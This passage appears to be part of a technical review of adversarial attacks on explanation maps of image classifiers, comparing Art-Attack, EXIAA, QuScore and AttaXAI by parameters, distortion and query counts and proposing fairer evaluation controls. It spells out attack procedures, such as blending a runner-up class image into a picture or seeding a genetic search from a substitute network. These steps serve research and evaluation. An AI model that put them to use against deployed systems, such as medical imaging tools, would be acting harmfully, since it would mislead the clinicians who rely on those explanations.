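The abstract by Williams and colleagues doesn't indicate whether they compared circles and pixel noise at equal distortion. An equal-distortion comparison with AttaXAI, an obvious rival, would require some care because its pseudocode has no distortion limit. AttaXAI's final mean squared error on ImageNet was about 0.033. With a limit of 0.05 per pixel value, the error can't exceed 0.0025. AttaXAI's error could be about 13 times that maximum or below it, depending on the scale of its pixel values, which isn't stated. A fair comparison would use the same number of queries and the same distortion limit for both attacks, and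 include a test of whether people can spot the changes.

### When the map is right to change

Suppose an attacker adds a pale disc that looks a little like a nodule to the lung in a chest X-ray, and the network's score now partly depends on it. A saliency map that highlights the disc is correct, and it may help the radiologist notice the tampering. Grad-CAM normally exposes adversarial patches in the same way. The attack is more harmful if the map instead highlights healthy tissue that doesn't influence the score.

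An evaluator can test this by covering the newly highlighted area and checking whether the class score falls. If it does, the network uses something in that area.

Random circles with the same sizes and the same limit, but drawn without any search, would be a useful control. If they changed the map almost as much as the evolved circles, the result would mainly show that the map responds to new objects, which isn't necessarily a fault.

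### Fewer parameters or larger shapes?

Circles have fewer numbers to adjust than pixel noise, and each number affects a whole region. Art-Attack's experiments can't separate these two effects, because adding circles also changes more of the picture. Five random circles cover roughly an eighth of a CIFAR-10 image, and 100 cover more than nine-tenths. Coverage may also explain why five rectangles did so much better than five circles, which have almost the same number of parameters. A rectangle with random corners covers a ninth of the image on average, about four times as much as a random circle.

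A better test would scramble the circles. The evaluator would compute the change that a set of circles makes to each pixel, then move these changes to other positions, using the same shuffle throughout the search. Each circle would then change scattered pixels instead of a connected region. The attack would still have 700 parameters, the same search method and almost exactly the same distortion, and moving a circle slightly would still affect mostly the same pixels.

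If scrambled circles changed Grad-CAM as quickly as intact ones, the advantage would come from having fewer parameters. If they hardly changed it, large shapes would be essential. The result might differ for an input-gradient map, where each pixel has its own score, so the test should include both explanation methods.

The opposite test, with large shapes and many parameters, would be less clean because using large shapes makes the search smaller, whatever the nominal number of parameters. The attacker could use 21,504 circles, which have exactly 150,528 parameters, but there are fewer independent ways to change large regions. For example, if each of the 49 Grad-CAM blocks could only shift evenly in three colour channels, there would be just 147.

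### Borrowing from another picture

In EXIAA, Pesce and colleagues go much further and leave just two numbers to set. Their attack makes one change to the image, with no search for a better one:

1. Find the runner-up class, the one with the second-highest score for the original image. For a picture of a dog, this might be "cat".
2. Among the available pictures of that class, choose the one that the classifier labels most confidently.
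3. Get the explanation map for that picture and select a share $k$ of the pixel values with positive scores, starting with the highest.
4. Blend the selected values into the original image.

If $x$ is a pixel value in the original and $\bar x$ is the value at the same place in the other picture, the result is

$$x' = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\bar x$$

At $\alpha = 0.06$, the attack puts in 6% of the cat at the selected places and leaves the others alone.

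Pesce and colleagues tested two ImageNet networks: ResNet-18, which is convolutional, and ViT-B16, a transformer that processes the picture as a sequence of patches. They compared EXIAA with Gaussian noise. These are the changes in the map for DeepLIFT SHAP, which averages DeepLIFT over several reference inputs, at $\alpha = 0.06$:

| Network | Share $k$ | EXIAA | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1% | 17.8% | 21.8% |
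| ResNet-18 | 10% | 52.8% | 49.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 80% | 87.7% | 72.1% |
| ViT-B16 | 1% | 45.4% | 21.6% |
| ViT-B16 | 10% | 109.3% | 56.3% |
| ViT-B16 | 80% | 156.9% | 89.4% |

EXIAA clearly beat the noise on ViT-B16, but on ResNet-18 the gap was small, and the noise did better when $k$ was 1%. EXIAA also changed the images slightly more than the noise did, measured by SSIM, so the two weren't compared at equal distortion. The average change in the predicted class's confidence was usually less than 5%.

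Each percentage is the total absolute change in the map divided by the original map's total. Unlike PCC, it also includes changes that only make the whole map stronger or weaker.

A "one-step" attack can also take many queries. An attacker with 50 pictures of cats would need 52: one for the dog, 50 to find the picture the model most confidently classifies as a cat, and one to check the result. They could reuse that picture for other images with the same runner-up class. In tests on CIFAR-10, a runner-up class always did at least as well as the average of the other classes, so choosing the class is worth some effort.

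Pesce and colleagues tested EXIAA only on saliency maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP. These are all pixel-level methods, so the results don't show that the attack can change Grad-CAM or LIME explanations. It might, since at high values of $k$ the altered image contains a faint image of a cat, which could activate the feature maps that Grad-CAM uses. But the attacker can't steer the explanation, because EXIAA never uses the altered image's explanation to improve the attack.

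### Starting from a substitute model

*Stealthy Query-Efficient Opaque Attack Against Interpretable Deep Learning* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2025) presents QuScore, an explanation-preserving attack that saves queries without reducing the number of parameters. Like the group's 2023 microbial genetic attack, QuScore runs much of its computation on a substitute network whose weights the attacker has.

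The attacker first runs a white-box attack called AdvEdge on the substitute for 300 steps. AdvEdge changes the substitute's prediction while keeping its map similar, and adds noise along edges in the parts of the image the map highlights. This produces five altered images, which the attacker submits to the real system. If one of them changes the class, the attack ends after five queries.

Otherwise, the attack switches to a genetic search. It picks two of the five candidates at random and makes a child that takes about 70% of its pixel values from the better-scoring parent and the rest from the other. It then flips the sign of about one in 10,000 of the child's values and replaces the weaker parent with the child. The search continues until the class changes or the attacker reaches 50,000 queries.

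On ImageNet with CAM, 95% to 100% of attacks succeeded, and the average number of queries ranged from 158 to 438 depending on the pair of networks. The median was five, so at least half of the successful attacks needed no genetic search because one of the images from the substitute already worked. Where the average was 438, the other attacks must have averaged at least 871 queries.

The averages here must also exclude failed attacks. If 5% of attacks had failed after 50,000 queries each, those failures alone would have added 2,500 queries to the average.

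These numbers are far below AttaXAI's 50,000 queries, but QuScore solves an easier problem because it can stop as soon as the model predicts any other class. Abdukhamidov and colleagues also count an attack as successful whenever the class changes, and measure afterwards how well the map was preserved. QuScore's genetic search uses only class scores, so the method depends on the starting images to keep the map intact.

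The query count also leaves out the work on the substitute, which requires no queries to the target but does require a suitable network. In the experiments, the substitute and the target had different designs but were both trained to recognise the same public image classes. Someone attacking a hospital's system might not have a substitute that similar to the target.

| Attack | Numbers adjusted | Aim | Queries |
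|---|---|---|---|
| Art-Attack, 100 circles | 700 | Chosen wrong class | 893–1,089 on average (CIFAR-10) |
| EXIAA | 2 | Any different map, same class | About 52 with 50 candidate pictures (calculated) |
| QuScore | Every pixel value | Any wrong class, same map | Median 5, average 158–438 (ImageNet, CAM) |

A substitute might also help with a prediction-preserving attack. The attacker could run a white-box attack on the substitute's Grad-CAM map, submit the altered image and see whether the real map moves the same way. QuScore's results don't show whether it would, because an image that fools two networks doesn't necessarily move their maps in the same direction. Testing this would take only two queries per image, one for the original and one for the altered version. If the map moved only part of the way, the attacker could use the altered image as the starting point for a search with circles.
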